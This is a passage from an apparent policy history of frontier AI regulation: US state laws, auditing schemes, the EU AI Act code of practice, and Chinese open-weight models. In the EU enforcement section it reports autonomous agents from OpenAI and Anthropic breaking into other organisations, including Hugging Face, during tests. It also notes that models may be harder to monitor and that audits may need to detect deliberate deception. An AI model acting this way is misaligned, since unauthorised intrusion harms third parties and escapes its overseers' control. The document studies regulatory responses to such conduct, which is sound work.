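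The bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before training such a model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the danger and take reasonable care to prevent a critical harm, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Unlike the licensing that Altman had suggested in 2023, the bill did not require an agency to approve a model in advance. But the attorney general could have sued, and if a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, 10% would have been about $10 million.

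### Copies that the developer no longer controls

Open-weight developers objected that these duties extended to "derivatives", which included exact copies of a model and most modified versions. If Tamarack had published its weights, it could not have stopped other people from removing the safeguards or switched off their copies.

Wiener amended the bill several times in response to criticism. He limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model responsible for the result. In August 2024 he also dropped a proposed state office for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". Supporters said reasonable care didn't require certainty, and that existing law already expected it of AI developers.

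The amendments dealt with the shutdown problem but only partly with the problem of copies. A cheaply altered version would still count as a derivative, so Tamarack would have had to consider before release what fine-tuning could do. It could have run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss. But if the test went badly and no safeguard survived fine-tuning, Tamarack would have had to keep the weights private. Supporters could reasonably call that the purpose of the bill, and opponents could call it a ban on open models above some unstated level of ability. Better drafting could not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about whether anyone should publish such a model.

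The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported SB 1047, while Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Critics said it would strengthen the largest AI companies at the expense of smaller ones. OpenAI also opposed the bill, which fits poorly with the theory that large developers want strict rules to keep competitors out.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

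The point about smaller models supports widening the bill at least as much as vetoing it. Judging a model by its setting, as IBM had recommended in 2023, doesn't help much with weights that anyone can download, because the developer can't know in advance where people will use them.

### Making companies follow their own frameworks

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, wrote that it forces major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protect whistleblowers. The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, although the governor had objected to singling out models by size. It differed from SB 1047 more in what it required developers to do.

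Under SB 53, a frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company decides which dangers are intolerable and what safeguards to apply. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments. The final law omits the annual outside audits that an earlier version would have required, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

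New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace most of the bill with California's text. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The New York law still requires somewhat more than California's. Companies must describe their safety measures "in detail", and a new state office will oversee the companies.

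| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it forbid a release? | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remained | No | No |
| Duty about modified copies | Reasonable care before release | None stated | None stated |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $3 million |

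State law now prohibits some of the failures described earlier. For example, a large developer would break the law if it released a frontier model in California without a transparency report, much as xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

But companies still decide what goes into their frameworks. These laws let a company raise a threshold or drop a pledge to pause if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" pausing, the company can comply without pausing.

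### What the laws ask of open-weight developers

Illinois adopted the same basic rules in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, shows most clearly how that template treats open weights. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. An open-weight developer must publish its transparency report by the day of release, and a large one must also have followed its framework.

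After that, the developer has few duties specific to the published copies. The framework has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights. Nobody has to be able to shut down a downloaded copy or take responsibility for what other people do to it. A developer must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it, but an open-weight developer can't monitor its model in use and may first hear of an incident from the news.

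One clause in the Illinois text is stricter. It excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that people could already find in a similar form, but only if they could find it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its model because an open model released last month gives the same instructions for making a weapon. This keeps each new release from expanding what counts as already available information. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same exclusions in the California and New York laws. The clause doesn't limit abilities such as breaking into a network, and the company still sets its own thresholds.

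The Illinois text counts the computing power of the original training together with that of later modifications, but it doesn't specify whether a small company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Even if the company qualifies, its duties would be light. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue needs to include only basic facts in its transparency report, such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

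### Private regulators under public authority

Someone has to check whether a company follows its framework, and a state attorney general is unlikely to employ many people who can test a frontier model. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposed a way to bring in private expertise. Government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

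This works best where government can measure the outcome. For instance, it can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. For the rarest dangers, such as AI-assisted pandemics, it would have to judge regulators by their methods, because it cannot count how many disasters they have prevented.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary version of the idea. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025), warned that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear their losses. It also noted that the certifiers would audit their own independence, and that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to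 become one. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys, who seldom agree on liability laws, both opposed the bill.

By mid-2026 the legal defence had been removed from the bill, which instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and one to recognise developers that substantially exceeded it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about AI in health care, finance, transport and every other field. The commission was later removed from the bill as well.

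### What the final texts provide

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify the standards. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only those on the register may sell audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law.

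Illinois had meanwhile become the first state to require audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, annually from 2028, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No |
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody, though they need "demonstrated competence" | The Government Operations Agency designates them | The same agency registers them |
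| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may, at market rates | The developer may pay reasonable fees |
| What may the auditor see? | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | No right of access | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
| Does an audit protect the developer in court? | Nothing in the audit provisions does so | Courts may consider it, but it doesn't decide the case | No provision |

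Illinois therefore requires audits but doesn't license auditors, while California will vet auditors but won't require frontier developers to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework", which fairly describes its designation scheme. The scheme could become more important if Illinois developers choose auditors that California has designated, or if Congress adopts a similar one.

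The protection that developers would have gained under the first SB 813 is almost gone. A developer can tell a court that a verifier assessed its model under a recognised standard, but an injured person can reply that the assessment missed the danger. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate Illinois bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer would not need an audit to qualify for this protection.

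### What a serious audit involves

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues describe auditors as verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require secure access to information the company doesn't publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that could detect deliberate deception.

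Suppose Tamarack claims its filter blocks requests for attack code. An auditor who reads only Tamarack's report can confirm only that Tamarack made the claim. With the test records, the auditor can confirm that Tamarack ran the tests and reported all the results. With access to the model and the filter, the auditor can try to defeat them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to check that customers get the same model and filter the auditor tested, and repeat that check after each update.

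An Illinois audit is mostly about compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed the Act, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Compliance includes following the developer's own framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough, so a developer with a lax one could pass.

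The developer can also limit access by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. Some of this is sensible, since security details on an auditor's laptop could be stolen. But an auditor who can't keep copies will struggle to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it. AB 1405 would require auditors to disclose gaps in their access, so readers would at least know when something was missing.

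Qualified auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers to lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. Technology trade groups called the field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups had an interest in saying so, but the long delay before the Illinois audits begin suggests that legislators also expected a shortage.

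### The danger of lenient auditors

When developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor known to be strict may lose business. Illinois tries to prevent this by forbidding developers and auditors to have a financial interest in each other and banning fees that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor's findings can still affect whether the developer hires it again the next year.

California's rules are more detailed. Under AB 1405, auditors may not review their own work, or audit an employer they left within the past year if they had worked on the matter under audit. The agency can remove auditors from the register for breaking the rules, and SB 813 provides for revoking a designation. An earlier provision would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so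 an auditor can take one as soon as the audit ends.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their readings independently rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

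AI audits would be harder to reform in this way. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also achieves little if only three or four firms can do the work. Still, a central fund would remove the auditor's fear of losing a client. Anthropic suggested something similar in June 2026: government would fund evaluators or arrange a pool, explore licensing them, and generally leave them free to publish their concerns. None of the three state laws includes a central fund.

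The Illinois law relies more on public disclosure. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Outsiders could then compare auditors and notice one that never found a fault. This is a useful check on careless work, but readers can't tell whether the redactions hide the most serious findings.

### Who bears the cost

Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the company's size, because the auditor has to understand the model and test its safeguards in every case. Suppose an annual audit costs any developer $2 million. The table gives invented figures for three frontier model developers.

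| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if everyone needs an audit | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | $20 million | 10% of revenue | Nothing |
| Linden | $600 million | 0.33% of revenue | 0.33% of revenue |
| Larch | $20 billion | 0.01% of revenue | 0.01% of revenue |

Without the threshold, Rowan would pay a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as Larch. The threshold removes that burden and leaves Linden worst off, but paying a third of a percent of its revenue is unlikely to ruin it. This is a strong answer to the objection that audits would crush small competitors. The threshold also includes affiliates' revenue, so Larch can't avoid audits by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

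Small audit firms could still be at a disadvantage. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported that a 2025 version of the bill would cost the state an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If the estimate still held and ten auditors split the whole cost equally, each would owe at least $500,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could pay much more easily than a small group of AI specialists.

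The maximum fines in Illinois are low compared with the hypothetical audit cost, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a court treated a missed audit as one violation, a developer that skipped its first audit would save at least $1 million even after paying the fine. Only from the second missed audit could the fine exceed the cost of the audit. A large company would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

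Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger. Rowan might have billions of dollars from investors, a very capable model and almost nothing to sell. An open-weight developer may have low revenue because it gives its models away. If Rowan published its weights, the Illinois law would require a short transparency report from it but no audit.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research and development, rather than models that cross a computing threshold. They argue that training computation is an increasingly poor measure of what a model can do, partly because newer models also gain ability from the computation they use while answering. Many risks also arise from how a company operates, such as how well it guards its secrets and how it uses unreleased models internally. A spending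 threshold would cover Rowan if it were spending its investors' billions on research, but not a university or start-up that trained one large model cheaply.

The state laws are a compromise between the two approaches, since their heaviest duties apply only to a company that has high revenue and trains a model above the computing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would fit the internal dangers better, because its duties could apply before the company had finished any particular model.

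It is weaker against a small company that builds something dangerous at low cost, perhaps by copying methods that larger competitors discovered. It also does little about published weights. Regulators could require Larch to test its model thoroughly before release, but someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards has neither Larch's budget nor its legal duties.

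## The European Union's code of practice, written with the companies (2024–2026)

The American state laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no revenue test, so it could also cover Rowan, which has billions from investors but almost nothing to sell. A model trained with more than 10^23 computing operations generally counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, it also counts as presenting "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also give this designation to a model that was trained with less computation but has comparable abilities.

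### Broad duties and a code to fill them in

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists four basic duties for every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must prepare technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model presents systemic risk, the company must also test it for weaknesses and possible misuse, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

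The code of practice is more detailed than the Act, which does not specify how many tests Tamarack should run on a model that finds software flaws, or what level of danger is unacceptable. The code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the code, while non-signatories must do so by other means. The official announcement, reproduced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories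 released*, wrote that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

But signing doesn't give a company immunity. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties. The code substitutes for those standards until they exist. If Tamarack signs, the Commission will mainly check whether Tamarack has done what the code describes, but could still find that it broke the Act. If Tamarack doesn't sign, it has to show the Commission both that its own methods are adequate and that it followed them.

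### How the code was drafted

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with four working groups, and the Commission's AI Office coordinated the work. The groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and managing risk inside companies. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national authorities. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

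Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the groups. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to the developers, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. In April 2025, two organisations that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the arrangement gave the companies privileged access and had helped them weaken the text.

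The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and critics objected, including several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. The final code tells signatories to look for other risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four dangers they must always analyse.

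The change is consistent with successful lobbying, but the experts may also have wanted the chapter to focus on dangers specific to the most advanced models. The workshops had a legitimate purpose, since developers know which tests are practical. The minutes only partly addressed the complaint, because someone who reads a company's argument afterwards cannot challenge it when it is made.

The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and xAI rejected two of the three chapters, but not the one on safety. Their objections therefore don't prove that the code is strict enough on safety.

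### What the safety chapter requires

A signatory with a systemic-risk model commits to a process that it must complete before release and repeat before any major update:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess and reduce risks, sets its thresholds, and notifies the AI Office.
2. **Identify the dangers.** It always considers four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for other systemic risks.
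3. **Analyse each one.** It works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.
4. **Compare the results with limits set in advance.** These limits must be measurable and based on what the model can do.
5. **Add safeguards and reassess if necessary.** The company releases the model only when it finds every risk acceptable.
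6. **Explain the decision to the AI Office.** A model report justifies the remaining risk and includes any available reports by outside evaluators.
7. **Keep watching.** After release, the company monitors the model, runs lighter tests, and tracks and reports serious incidents.

The company must also protect the model from theft, make specific people responsible for managing its risks, and not retaliate against employees who report concerns to the authorities.

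In the fourth step, the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments and California's SB 53. But the code requires it to set that limit before it knows whether a model will pass, so it cannot relax the limit just before launch. Measurable limits would also fix the vagueness about tolerable risk that Stelling and colleagues criticised.

The code exempts a company from outside evaluation if no qualified evaluator is available, or if the company shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code. To show this, it needs detailed information about the other model, which it will usually have only for its own models and perhaps for open-weight ones. The second exemption saves repeated work on small updates, but a mistake in the first evaluation could carry over to later models.

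The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if a model may pose more risk than comparable ones already available in the EU, and only as far as the summaries help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The first condition is another marginal-risk test whose baseline rises with every release.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the number of early signatories at 26. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, and xAI as a signatory to one chapter.

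| Company | What it signed | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon | Whole code | Accepted it as a way to comply |
| Google | Whole code | Warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences |
| Mistral | Whole code | Accepted it as a way to comply |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" |
| Meta | Nothing | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act |
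| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu | Nothing | No reasons reported |

xAI thought that the Act and the code had a part that promoted safety, but that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It therefore has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in another way. As Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out, companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories do.

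Mistral and Meta had both built their reputations on open weights, but only Mistral signed the code. Mistral had promised a safety framework in Seoul and never published one. Under the code, it needs one for any model with systemic risk, and the AI Office can ask for that framework even if Mistral never publishes it.

### What the Act asks of open models

The Act exempts developers from two of the four basic duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They need not prepare the technical documentation for the authorities or the information for businesses that build on the model. A licence with commercial restrictions like Llama 2's would probably not count as free and open-source.

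The exemption makes sense for documentation because people who have the model can examine much of what the documents would describe. It does not cover the copyright policy or the training data summary. Weights don't show which books or websites a developer used, so without the summary, authors would have no easy way to learn whether a model was trained on their work.

As Arab48 also explains, the exemption ends when a model presents systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model therefore has the same duties as one that keeps them private. Publishing a dangerous model does not stop it from helping an attacker, and according to the Act's preamble, a developer may find its duties harder to carry out once an open model is public.

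It can't perform all of them equally well, because it can't monitor downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues write that the code acknowledges this difficulty. It encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the businesses and people who use the model.

Warnings and documentation won't deter a criminal, so most of the protection has to come from the assessment before release. For open weights, that assessment needs a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. A model that would pass if Tamarack kept it on its own servers might fail if Tamarack intended to publish it. The code would then require Tamarack to keep the weights private until it had better safeguards.

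Opponents of SB 1047 had objected that a similar result amounted to a hidden ban on capable open models. Under the code, Tamarack sets its own limits, which weakens both that objection and the protection the code provides.

### The Commission's new powers

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, which gave companies time to work with the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

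Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although this would not remove copies already downloaded. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

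For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, far above the $3 million that Illinois can charge for a repeat violation. For a company with €20 million, it is €15 million, or three-quarters of turnover. The Commission can impose less, but the maximum gives even a very large company a financial reason to cooperate.

The powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* called the attack the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July on incidents involving their models.

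### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. One set asked developers of advanced models how they kept people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. Another set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had either not published their training data summaries or not answered informal questions.

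Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that not every developer had received a safety request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. In October, she told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission had therefore questioned two American companies that had signed the code as well as Chinese companies that had not.

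The requests were headed "Simple request for information", but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as formal and legally binding. According to Euractiv, the Commission must issue a second request before it can fine a company for not responding. Giving a false or misleading answer is riskier than not responding. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

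### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

By October some lawyers were questioning whether the Act applied at all, arguing that it covers only models already on the market, while the agents had attacked other organisations during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

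The official's position has practical appeal, since a company shouldn't escape the safety rules just because its model caused damage before the planned launch. But a law about products on the market doesn't obviously cover a product that enters other people's systems by accident, and only a court can settle the point. The dispute matters less when the model is already on sale, or when the question is whether the company's wider safety practices are adequate.

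If the Act covers a model only once it has escaped, the AI Office can respond to a containment failure but may struggle to inspect the containment beforehand. Under the code, companies are supposed to assess risks before release, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during the testing that those assessments depend on.

### Follow-up questions in November

On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

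The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

Press reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), had described the Commission as investigating the two companies since October. In November, however, Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a step the Commission could take after requesting information. The AI Office was examining the companies' conduct, but she did not announce a formal case against either.

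The Commission may not want to rely on the companies' answers for long. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked in an open letter for more capacity of this kind, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves.

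### Four months without a known penalty

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine or corrective order under these rules. This is weak evidence that the companies were complying, because the AI Office had held its powers for only four months and was still collecting facts, and such cases can be slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that set a five-year limit for imposing fines. Any of six investigative steps could restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. The draft may not apply to every case about a general-purpose model.

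The lack of a fine also doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to punish American companies, since in July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. But it had more experience with that law, and deciding whether a company favours its own services in search results is quite different from deciding whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable.

The code's effect on safety is still uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed all of it, but their agents broke into other organisations anyway. Adherence was therefore not enough to prevent serious failures, though the incidents began before the Commission could enforce anything, and their legal status is disputed. Nobody knows how many similar incidents would have happened without the code.

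The clearest gain so far is in what regulators can find out from companies. Britain's AISI lost its early look at Mythos 5.1 and could do nothing about it, whereas the Commission can demand answers about incidents and fine a company that misleads it. The companies' reports have been incomplete, but the Commission can keep asking, and it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

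## Chinese open-weight models and the fight over American ones (2025–2026)

DeepSeek, one of the Chinese developers that did not sign the EU's code, changed the American debate over open weights months before the code appeared. In January 2025 it published R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download R1, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was only a few months old. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts R1's reported training cost at under $6 million, about a thousandth of what Dario Amodei had expected a frontier training run to cost by 2025 or 2026.

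That comparison exaggerates the saving. R1 matched a model from 2024, whereas Amodei was forecasting the cost of later, more capable ones. DeepSeek's figure also left out its earlier research and experiments. But a Chinese company had come close to the frontier and given its model away.

Before DeepSeek released R1, Americans had mostly argued about whether open weights would help criminals more than researchers and small companies. After the release, they argued about China too. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls the release a "strategic shock" that led policymakers to see openness as a cheap way for adversaries to catch up. Others concluded that developers everywhere would build on Chinese models unless American companies offered good open ones.

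### Washington encourages American open models

The Trump administration at first acted on the second lesson. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The plan left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly, and promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power. It also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration's reason for not restricting open weights was competition with China, whereas the NTIA had declined to restrict them a year earlier because it had too little evidence of danger.

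According to Yang's *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China* (2025), OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a closed model.

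Meta moved from open release to a similar position. In 2025 it delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and said "novel safety concerns" might lead it to keep its most capable future models closed. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. It returned to open release on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin gives as an example of a model that can run on a personal device. No American law had required either company to keep its best model closed.

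In November 2025 The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 laboratories each in the United States and China that released good open models. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences than the Chinese ones.

### How many people use Chinese models

The Manhattan Institute collected figures on downloads and use for its October 2026 paper. The download figures come from Hugging Face, and the first two usage figures come from a study by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Tokens measure how much work the models do.

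| Period | What it measures | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to February 2026 | Downloads from Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% |
| Late 2024 | OpenRouter tokens, Chinese open-weight models | 1.2% | Not given |
| 2025, at its peaks | OpenRouter tokens, Chinese open-weight models | Nearly 30% | Not given |
| April 2026 | OpenRouter tokens, models from Chinese laboratories | Over 45% | Not given |

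Licences help explain this. Among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models carried the very permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones.

Neither measure covers the whole market. A single download may go unused or serve a million customers. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models, and its data exclude traffic from people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic.

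A model's share of tokens can also differ greatly from its share of spending. Forkast lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 at $50. If customers bought 45 million output tokens from DeepSeek and 55 million from Claude, DeepSeek would have 45% of the tokens but less than half a percent of the spending. Real customers also choose from many models priced in between, but token share still overstates how much they spend on the cheaper ones.

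Counts of derivatives, the models people make by modifying a published one, are even less certain. The Manhattan Institute reports 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. A year earlier, AI Frontiers had reported 160,000 for Qwen and 140,000 for Meta's Llama. The two organizations must have counted differently. Both put Qwen first, but its lead in the AI Frontiers figures is only about 14 percent.

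### What happens to prices

Any company with enough servers can sell access to an open-weight model, whereas only the developer of a closed model and the cloud companies it chooses can sell access to that model. Suppose the computing for a million tokens costs 40 cents. A sole supplier can charge $3 if customers will pay it. If five hosts offer the same weights, a host charging $3 will lose its customers to one charging 50 cents, because the product is nearly identical.

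According to the Manhattan Institute, this kind of competition among hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks pushes prices towards the cost of computing. R Street says GLM-5.2 costs about a fifth as much as leading American models and performs within a percentage point of them. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI found larger gaps in ability, so customers might not get the same quality on hard tasks at the lower price.

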